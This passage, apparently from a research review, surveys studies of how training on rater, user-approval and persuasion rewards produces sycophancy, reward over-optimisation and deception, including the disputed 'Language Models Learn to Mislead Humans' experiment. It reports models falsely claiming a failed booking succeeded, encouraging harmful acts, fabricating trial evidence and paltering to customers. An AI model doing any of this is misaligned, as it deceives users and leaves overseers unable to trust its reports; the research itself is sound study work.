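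These results fit the theory and also show that the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The 30 to 40 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their position, and the researchers did not control for this. The reward models were also small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

The paper proposes a correction, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

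λ = the larger of 0 and β × log(M_agree / M_correct)

If the polished falsehood in the earlier illustration were the agreeing answer, λ on the hard question would be 0.6, equal to the falsehood's lead over the true answer, and both answers would stay at 50 per cent. The penalty stops training from adding to sycophancy but doesn't remove any the model started with. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more than the starting model, the penalty produces the one closest to the model ordinary RLHF would produce. They did not train a model this way, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

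To use the penalty, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may reward responses that the detector misses, such as those that support the user through selective framing without openly agreeing. The developer must also know which beliefs are false. That is possible for beliefs about muscle and fat, but not for the belief that Germany bears most of the blame for the First World War, so the penalty does not work for questions with several defensible answers.

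Biased ratings may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up another model's sycophancy even from training data on neutral subjects. OLMo 3, an open model, became sycophantic when trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples had only a weak effect, so removing flattery from the preference data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

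Replacing human raters with an automated judge does not necessarily help either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes training a model on the verdicts of an automated judge that was told either to emphasise or to suppress a particular value. The values were chosen because they were likely to encourage agreement. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the value produced more unwarranted agreement than suppressing it in every case.

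### Over-optimisation of the reward model

In the polish example, the reward model predicts the raters correctly, and the fault lies in what they prefer. Reward models also make mistakes, which optimisation can exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and checked its answers with the gold one.

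The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and optimising beyond that point lowers the gold model's score. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores.

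Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

The KL penalty did not solve the problem in their experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show mathematically that the penalty can work when extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. When these errors are more common, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward without being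 more useful than the starting model. In the reward models they tested, extreme errors appeared to be rare enough.

Not every flawed score causes quality to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, and so still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do harm when they inflate the scores of the kind of answer that optimisation moves the model towards.

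The pattern has nevertheless appeared in newer forms of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The model's score on a separate test peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72 per cent. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. The paper describes this behaviour in its subtitle as "strategic abstention", so accuracy may have fallen partly because some answers avoided a conclusion rather than giving a false one.

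More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed that rule exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the improvement by only about 40 per cent. The pattern held even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

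Random rating mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grow, but a shared preference for polish does not. The gold-model experiments cannot detect such a preference because they define the gold model's scores as correct. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and note that raters may choose options that only appear to match what they want, as when a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

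## The disputed experiment on models that learn to mislead raters

Testing whether training exploits weaknesses in human judgement requires real people as judges and questions with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They reported that RLHF made a model's wrong answers much harder for people to catch but did not make the model better at the task. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Three other researchers later found faults in the experiment's training code that undermine much of the result.

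Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended". Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, by telling a model to deceive people, training it on malicious examples or designing a reward that was easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues said they had used a standard RLHF procedure, so a developer with good intentions could get the same result. Much of the dispute is about whether the procedure was standard.

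### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answer. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. Each problem had an average of 34 automatic tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

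The researchers used two small open models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models by reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- a general reward model for the reading task, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts
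- a task-specific reward model for the reading task, trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about QuALITY questions
- a fixed rule for the programming task, which rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem

The researchers used the rule in place of human judgement because they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Verdicts from the full set of tests correlated with people's at only 0.49.

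Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge the models' outputs. The reading judges were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage, so the judges could only skim or search it. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had started with 45 candidates for reading and 20 for programming and dropped those who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, so the remaining judges were probably harder to fool than average.

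### More convincing but no more correct

For each task, the judges assessed pre- and post-RLHF answers to 250 questions without knowing which model had written them. The answers' correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The table shows how the judges' verdicts changed.

| Set-up | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after (%) |
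|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. This makes the comparison fair but probably leaves only about 100 questions in each set-up.

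Depending on the set-up, between 71 and 90 per cent of judges made more errors when judging output written after RLHF, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. The programming result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), with only ten programmers. The judges also put in no less effort. The reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and tested them a little more.

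Wen and colleagues also read the judges' comments to see what had convinced them. In the reading task, the model already invented evidence before RLHF, some of it nonsense, and its inventions became more plausible afterwards. The trained model also chose more convincing quotations for wrong answers. One question was whether the Belphins, who govern the Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or aliens. Both versions of the model wrongly argued for aliens and quoted the story. A judge saw that the earlier version's quotation did not support its answer, but thought the trained model had supplied "the evidence needed".

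The earlier version of the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model stuck to its choice, and its errors of reasoning were subtler. Raters have good reason to prefer a consistent argument, which is normally better than one that contradicts itself. But incoherence had helped them spot wrong answers, and training made the arguments more coherent while leaving the answers wrong.

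The programs changed similarly, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. They were also less likely to contain the errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of it but often failed the judge's first test.

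"Mislead" describes the effect on the judges, and the experiment does not show that the model internally represented the right answer. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on this model. Wen and colleagues concluded that deliberately built examples are a poor guide to misleading behaviour that arises by itself. The detector could also have failed because the model did not internally represent that its programs were wrong.

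### Faults in the training code

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) grew out of a plan to build on the experiment. Chandna and colleagues began by re-running the reading task with the general reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original, but the trained model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues had released from before RLHF already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time. Chandna and colleagues went through the code to find out why.

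They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of a typical passage, before the model saw it in training. Llama 2 could have taken about eight times as much. To measure the effect, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6 per cent of the training examples and 86.4 per cent of the validation examples. These figures depend on one model's judgement, but GPT-4o could clearly understand the stories, since it answered more than nine in ten of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

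The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they had to score the argument on how it sounded and whether it seemed likely. The model's answers were usually guesses, and the reward models could not tell good guesses from bad ones. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original model's accuracy was about 52 per cent before RLHF and 50 per cent after it, which is chance level with two options. So "correctness barely moved" does not mean what a reader of the original paper would assume, because the model had almost nothing to learn correctness from.

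Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they complain that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in the paper's appendix lists the question, the options and the answer with its argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. However, the main text does not discuss the omission, and the table does not indicate that the model in training saw a shortened story.

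The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged the dense programs that judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this task, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### The corrected run

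Chandna and colleagues made three changes to repair the reading experiment. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model of similar size that can take much longer inputs. And they rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model had to assess whether the answer was correct. They also told the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word.

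After these changes, accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at chance in the original. (A training curve in the appendix instead shows a rise from 36 to 70 per cent.) RLHF with a reward model trained on general human preferences therefore made this model considerably more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human feedback always favours rhetoric.

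Because three things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes one change to see its effect. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions but hid the story from the reward model and cut it short for the trained model, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which supports their view that access to the story produced the improvement.

Their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing and shortened stories, but their own ablation does not support this. Reward hacking, which they define in this experiment as a rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return when they restored the faults. Either the newer model or the new instructions had already removed it. They argue elsewhere that the original result is fragile whichever change removed it, which is reasonable, since an effect that disappears with a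 newer model or better instructions may not tell developers much about their own systems.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups, because each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days and they lacked the resources for more. They also did not repeat the human study, so they can show that the corrected model was right more often, but not that people caught more of its remaining errors. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong, and the original paper's most striking figures concern wrong answers. No later replication with human judges seems to have appeared.

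The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' approval has produced misleading behaviour in real products. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how often this happens when developers train on the judgements of paid raters.

### The original authors' reply

The version of the re-examination posted on the discussion site LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply by Wen's team that the conference version leaves out. The team describes its work as a "model organism", a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study the flaw's effects. On this view, the weak reward models were part of the design, but the researchers did not intend the model to fool people. They had not told it to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, and the people who judged it differed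 from the reward models it had learned to satisfy.

They also defend the set-up as realistic. They say they hid the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check every claim against a long document, and because earlier studies had used judges with less information than the model. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs. The leading developers may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many other companies may not.

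The point about raters is partly fair, since Hosking's raters missed most factual errors even when instructed to look things up. But a rater who skims a passage for three minutes can still find some errors, and the reward models had no passage. Chandna and colleagues also note that judges in the earlier studies had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine and, in some versions, an opponent arguing for the other answer.

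The defence of the shortened stories is weaker. A developer might well have only raters who cannot check everything, but would have no reason to hide the material from the model too. A commenter on the LessWrong post also objected that the original paper had presented its training as natural, in contrast to studies that used rewards designed for exploitation. Wen's team concede that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about where to draw the line. For the Oxford charge, though, whether the training is called natural matters less than whether developers train under similar conditions, and few would choose to train a model on questions it has no means of answering.

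### Persuasion when the judge cannot check

Nobody has disputed the human judgements. People with the passage in front of them accepted wrong answers far more often after this training than before. The reading results therefore show that a small model can learn to make guesses convincing, and that an argument optimised for a reward model can persuade people too. They do not show a model giving up truth for persuasion, because the model rarely had the correct answer in the first place.

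A narrower claim might still hold, that training favors persuasion over truth when the judge has no means to check. This fits the earlier illustration with a plain true answer and a polished false one, where q was the chance that raters notice an error. Hiding the story from the reward model pushed q close to zero, so the model earned almost no reward for truth and was rewarded for polish instead. Since it usually could not tell which option was true, it learned to argue better for whichever one it picked, while its accuracy stayed at chance.

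The reading task cannot confirm this explanation, however, because neither the model nor the reward model had the full story. Chandna and colleagues gave it either to both or to neither. A cleaner test would give the full story to the model but not to the reward model. If accuracy then stayed flat and people accepted more wrong answers, the reward model's lack of information would be to blame. If accuracy rose anyway, the shortened stories would have been the main problem.

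The programming task comes closer to such a test. The model saw the whole problem in about two-thirds of cases, and its reward came from a pair of automatic tests that did check the code but were too easy to pass. Approval rose by 14.3 points, correctness hardly rose, and judges accepted many more faulty programs. Because the reward did not come from a model trained on ratings, the result is as much a warning about incomplete tests as about human feedback. It also comes from one small model and ten judges.

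Another comparison by Wen and colleagues supports the narrower claim. They rewarded models for true correctness, measured by the QuALITY answers and the full set of programming tests, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, and wrong outputs fooled people far less often than after training with the weaker rewards. Arguments in the reading task became rather unconvincing, since nothing rewarded them, and judges often said they were unsure. This run probably used the same shortened stories, and if so, the model could learn something even from those when it was rewarded for correct answers.

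Other research reaches similar conclusions without testing persuasion directly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* traces deceptive behaviour to information hidden from raters, and a summary of the paper identifies the experiment by Wen and colleagues as the most closely related work. *ContextRL* (2026) reports on reward models for systems that handle both images and text. With reference material, these reward models caught more answers that had a correct conclusion but faulty reasoning. With enough of it, smaller reward models did about as well as larger ones. A developer may therefore gain more from giving a reward model relevant documents than from making it bigger.

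The researchers in Wen's study could count errors only because every question had one correct answer. For a question about the causes of the First World War, more documents would help a judge catch an invented quotation, but there is no answer key for how selective an accurate account may be. The narrower claim implies that persuasion should have the most influence on judgments of questions like this, but testing that would require a measure of quality other than correctness, which neither team used.

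## Training on user approval and on persuasion

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters judged whether an answer was right. Developers can also reward a model for pleasing its users or for changing what people believe. Suppose a model writes an account of the causes of the First World War. A rater might compare it with another account and pick the better one. A student with an essay due in the morning might click the thumbs-up button because the account is short and clear. A researcher could ignore both opinions, ask the student before and after reading how much blame Germany deserves, and reward the model for the change.

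Raters can at least look for errors as part of their job, but users often have no reason to, and may give feedback before finding out whether the answer was any good. When a model is instead rewarded for changing people's beliefs, it gets the same reward for a given change whether it used good evidence or an invented telegram.

### A customer who cannot see the product

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied satisfaction in a simulated shop. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The customer can see little more than the prices. The chatbot also has a list of each product's features, some of them marked as not specified. It therefore has information that the customer judging it lacks, which was not the case in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

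The researchers trained two small open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, on 10,000 paired comparisons of customer service conversations. The paper calls this RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but the feedback came from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer, decided what to buy and chose between the conversations in each pair.

A separate score measured how well the customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's. During training, satisfaction rose while this score fell, dropping below zero for Llama 2.

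Liang and colleagues explain this by the timing of the feedback. Customers who rate the service before the television arrives are rating their own expectations of it, which the chatbot's claims have shaped. To fix this, the researchers simulate the purchase, show the judge whether the product met the requirement, and only then ask for a rating. Models trained on this delayed feedback satisfied customers and served them better.

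The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on delayed feedback. Straight after the conversation, people rated the first version 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first version and 23 per cent for the second.

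So people did not notice that the first chatbot was misleading them, but they barely preferred it either. Training on a difference of 0.05 points would have reinforced its behaviour very little. The simulated customer evidently rewarded false claims enough for the chatbot to learn to make them. It is unclear whether real customers would have done the same, especially because language models used as judges favoured flattery more than people did in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

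### What the chatbot knew and what it claimed

Most of the same researchers examined the trained models more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named after Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to truth. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, changing only the chatbot's information about the cheapest product. The product had the feature the customer wanted in the first version and lacked it in the second. In the third, the chatbot wasn't told either way. The table shows the percentage of answers claiming the product had the feature.

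| Chatbot's information | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

For Llama 3, the association between the information and the claim fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect connection). The paper describes the trained model as largely indifferent to the truth. That is a little strong, since Llama 3 still said a feature was absent in 26 per cent of the cases where it was absent, and in only 1 per cent of the cases where it was present.

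To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, the researchers asked it separately whether the product had the feature and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then compared beliefs with claims:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the belief and the claim. An honest speaker scores near 0 on the index, and so does a systematic liar, whose claims consistently reverse its beliefs. A speaker whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's beliefs stayed largely intact while its claims became less closely related to them.

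The conclusion is plausible because the question was easy. The model only had to read a list in its own prompt, and nothing in the training would have impaired that ability. But the measure of belief is crude. It uses the probability of the first token of a reply, which the researchers concede may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The question also allowed only yes or no, so the answer is a poor guide to belief when the list did not specify the feature, and false claims increased most in those cases.

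The trained models also misled customers without saying anything plainly false. One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, Llama 3 correctly named a model at $302. After training, it recommended one at $268 as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and popularity, but did not mention that the list left its filter unspecified. This is close to paltering, the paper's term for using true statements to create a false impression. In a regression, paltering reduced customers' results by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 after, while the effect of unverified claims hardly changed.

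These counts of misleading language are weaker evidence than the table of false claims. A language model labelled the answers, and although it matched the majority of human judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, the ten people who judged each answer agreed with one another only slightly. The definition of "weasel words" also includes phrases such as "many experts say", so a fair sentence like "Some historians blame Germany" might count as a fault. Weasel words were the most common fault in answers on political subjects from five widely used models, but the figures do not separate evasion from honest reports of disagreement.

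Outside the shop, the effects were smaller. Misleading language increased by 8 to 10 per cent in scenarios with other kinds of assistant, compared with 27 to 58 per cent in the shop. On TrustLLM, a collection of general tests, Llama 3's average score for avoiding hallucination fell from 0.44 to 0.43.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot users click thumbs up or thumbs down on answers but rarely compare two answers. Developers get these clicks for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's safety-trained version of Llama 3 on such clicks from simulated users. The model initially behaved well in nearly all their scenarios, but it learned to behave badly within a few rounds of training.

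In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Simulated users tended to rate the model lower for admitting the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking about the weather in New York. In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they approved of encouragement. On political questions, it inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

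The researchers had largely built these preferences into the simulated users, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to satisfy them. A more informative test mixed users who rewarded harmful encouragement with others who did not. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving sound advice to everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably miss this. The backgrounds were a stronger cue than they might be in real life, because the researchers had asked for ones that implied a gullible or over-dependent person.

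The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety data into training and having a language model filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening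 Flattery*).

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training methods and build more guardrails for honesty.

This episode shows that the problem can reach a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which no simulation can show. It is limited evidence about causes, because the diagnosis is OpenAI's own, the company refers to more than one change, and the complaint was about flattery and bad encouragement, not factual errors. If the diagnosis is right, it is also a reason not to treat all feedback alike, since the company's existing reward had restrained the flattery that users' clicks encouraged.

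### Persuading people about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in people's beliefs rather than their satisfaction with the answers. Nearly 77,000 adults in Britain rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side. The study compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A language model with web search checked more than 466,000 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

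The researchers also tried to make two open Llama models more persuasive. One method was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a reward model trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much the listener's opinion would change. At each turn, the reward model picked the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies (best-of-n sampling), without changing the language model itself.

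The table shows the effect of each method, along with two other comparisons from the study, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for persuasion, Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
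| Instruction to fabricate, largest Llama | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Selecting replies for persuasiveness slightly reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning made the models more accurate, even though the researchers had chosen the examples for their persuasiveness. The Oxford charge covers both fine-tuning and human feedback, but this result is a reason to judge them separately.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them more information. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive, and it worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change on average. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under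 other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a model making more claims gets more of them wrong, rather than that false claims persuade better than true ones. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. This evidence suggests that a reward for persuasion harms accuracy because it encourages models to make more claims without penalizing errors. A developer could therefore add a penalty for errors without necessarily losing much persuasive power.

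Informed people disagree about tax and immigration, so this experiment's questions have several defensible answers. The fact-checking measures only whether claims are accurate, so a model that defended its assigned side using only accurate claims would get a perfect score, however much it left out.

### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, went further and trained models with belief change as the reward. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. In each simulated trial, or game, a small model plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. Over three rounds, it tries to convince a juror that the defendant is guilty. After each round, the juror states a probability of guilt between 0 and 1. The reward was:

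final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score rewarded replies laid out in the required way. No part of the reward depended on whether the prosecutor's evidence was real, although its instructions required it to be honest about what it presented. The researchers trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. The juror was a larger Qwen model, in a neutral version that started at 0.5 and a stubborn version that started at 0.1.

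Training made both prosecutors much more persuasive. The stubborn juror's average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 with the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the larger one. The largest possible change was 0.9, so the juror ended up almost certain of guilt. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, the smaller model fabricated evidence in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73 per cent of games against the neutral one. Both models also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

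In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a public house. Surveillance cameras did not exist in the period these records cover, and a human juror would presumably have objected. The model juror's instructions warned that the prosecutor might withhold evidence, but said that any evidence it revealed was true. This discouraged objections and pushed q, the chance that the judge notices an error in the earlier illustration, close to zero. The experiment therefore shows what training does when fabrication is very unlikely to be noticed, and the rise from one to six is not an estimate of what would happen with human listeners.

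### Whether the model recognised its own fabrications

Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models from each stage whether these claims about the case were true. They asked once outside the game and once during it, while the model was still acting as prosecutor. The models could see the list of evidence both times.

Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, perhaps because they had become more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognising any given set of claims, and all the models did worse while playing the prosecutor. The researchers conclude that some fabrications were deliberate and others were mistakes that the model did not recognise as false.

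In the shop experiment, by contrast, training seemed to leave the model's beliefs intact. The tasks may explain the difference. Checking whether a list includes an OLED screen is easier than checking a claim about a murder against a long list of testimony, particularly for a model that has just made the claim. So training can make a model's statements diverge from its beliefs in one task, while in another it also makes the beliefs less accurate.

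Wei and colleagues also trained the models to spot fabrications, using examples of real, altered and invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at detecting fabrications but used about as many forbidden strategies per game as before, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause.

### Attempts to keep persuasion honest

The researchers classified 42 persuasion strategies and marked 11 as forbidden, including fabrication, misrepresentation, threats and telling the juror what to believe. Listing the allowed and forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced the use of forbidden ones by only 6 per cent in the smaller model and 14 per cent in the larger. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced their use further, but training on belief change soon undid most of the improvement. In some games, the model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden but still used it in its argument.

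Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden strategy used in a game. This penalty was a third of the most the prosecutor could gain from a stubborn juror. After 200 training steps, the use of forbidden strategies had fallen by 57 per cent in the smaller model and 55 per cent in the larger. When the models had first learned from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, the reductions were 72 and 60 per cent. Threats and other forms of pressure fell more than distortions of fact.

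Training the models to be honest as well made them less persuasive than training on belief change alone, which had increased belief change by about 75 per cent in the smaller model and 130 per cent in the larger. With the penalty alone, the increases were 27 and 26 per cent. With the clean examples as well, they were 31 and 49 per cent.

The same Qwen model acted as juror, identified forbidden strategies for the penalty and produced the final counts, so the prosecutors could in principle have learned to fool the auditor instead of improving. This is less likely because computer scientists reviewed 30 games, some from penalised models, and agreed with 95 per cent of the auditor's verdicts. But 30 games is a small sample, and distortion of facts is the hardest fault to audit.

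Honest arguments persuaded the juror too. In 8,800 games, Wei and colleagues measured how each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for case difficulty, prosecutor model and prompt type. Misrepresentation, fabrication and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeal was also associated with greater belief change. These are correlations, and the list of allowed strategies is generous, since it includes time pressure and priming (using small cues to influence people). The penalised models are more direct evidence that honest arguments persuade, because they became more persuasive while using fewer forbidden strategies.

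### From persuasion training to ordinary assistants

The political and courtroom models were told to take a side, so their results apply most directly to systems that sell, negotiate or campaign. Most people who ask a chatbot about the First World War have not asked it to persuade them, and its developer probably has not measured their opinions before and after the conversation. The shop chatbot is closer to an ordinary assistant because it was told to help the customer, but during training another model played the customer.

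The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI changed the model during ordinary development, without any persuasion training by Hackenburg and colleagues. The newer version was more persuasive and much less accurate. Its drop in accuracy was several times larger than the drop caused by the researchers' own reward model. But both versions were instructed to persuade in these conversations, and outsiders cannot tell which part of OpenAI's training caused the larger drop.

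None of these experiments changed the kind of reward while keeping the judge's knowledge the same. Wei's juror and Williams's travellers could not detect the falsehoods, so the results may be due as much to the judges' ignorance as to rewarding belief or approval. The shop experiment comes closest to separating the two causes. It kept customer satisfaction as the reward and changed only what the judge knew, which made the chatbot much more honest. The corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues also suggests that the judge's knowledge matters, since accuracy rose when the reward model had access to the story.

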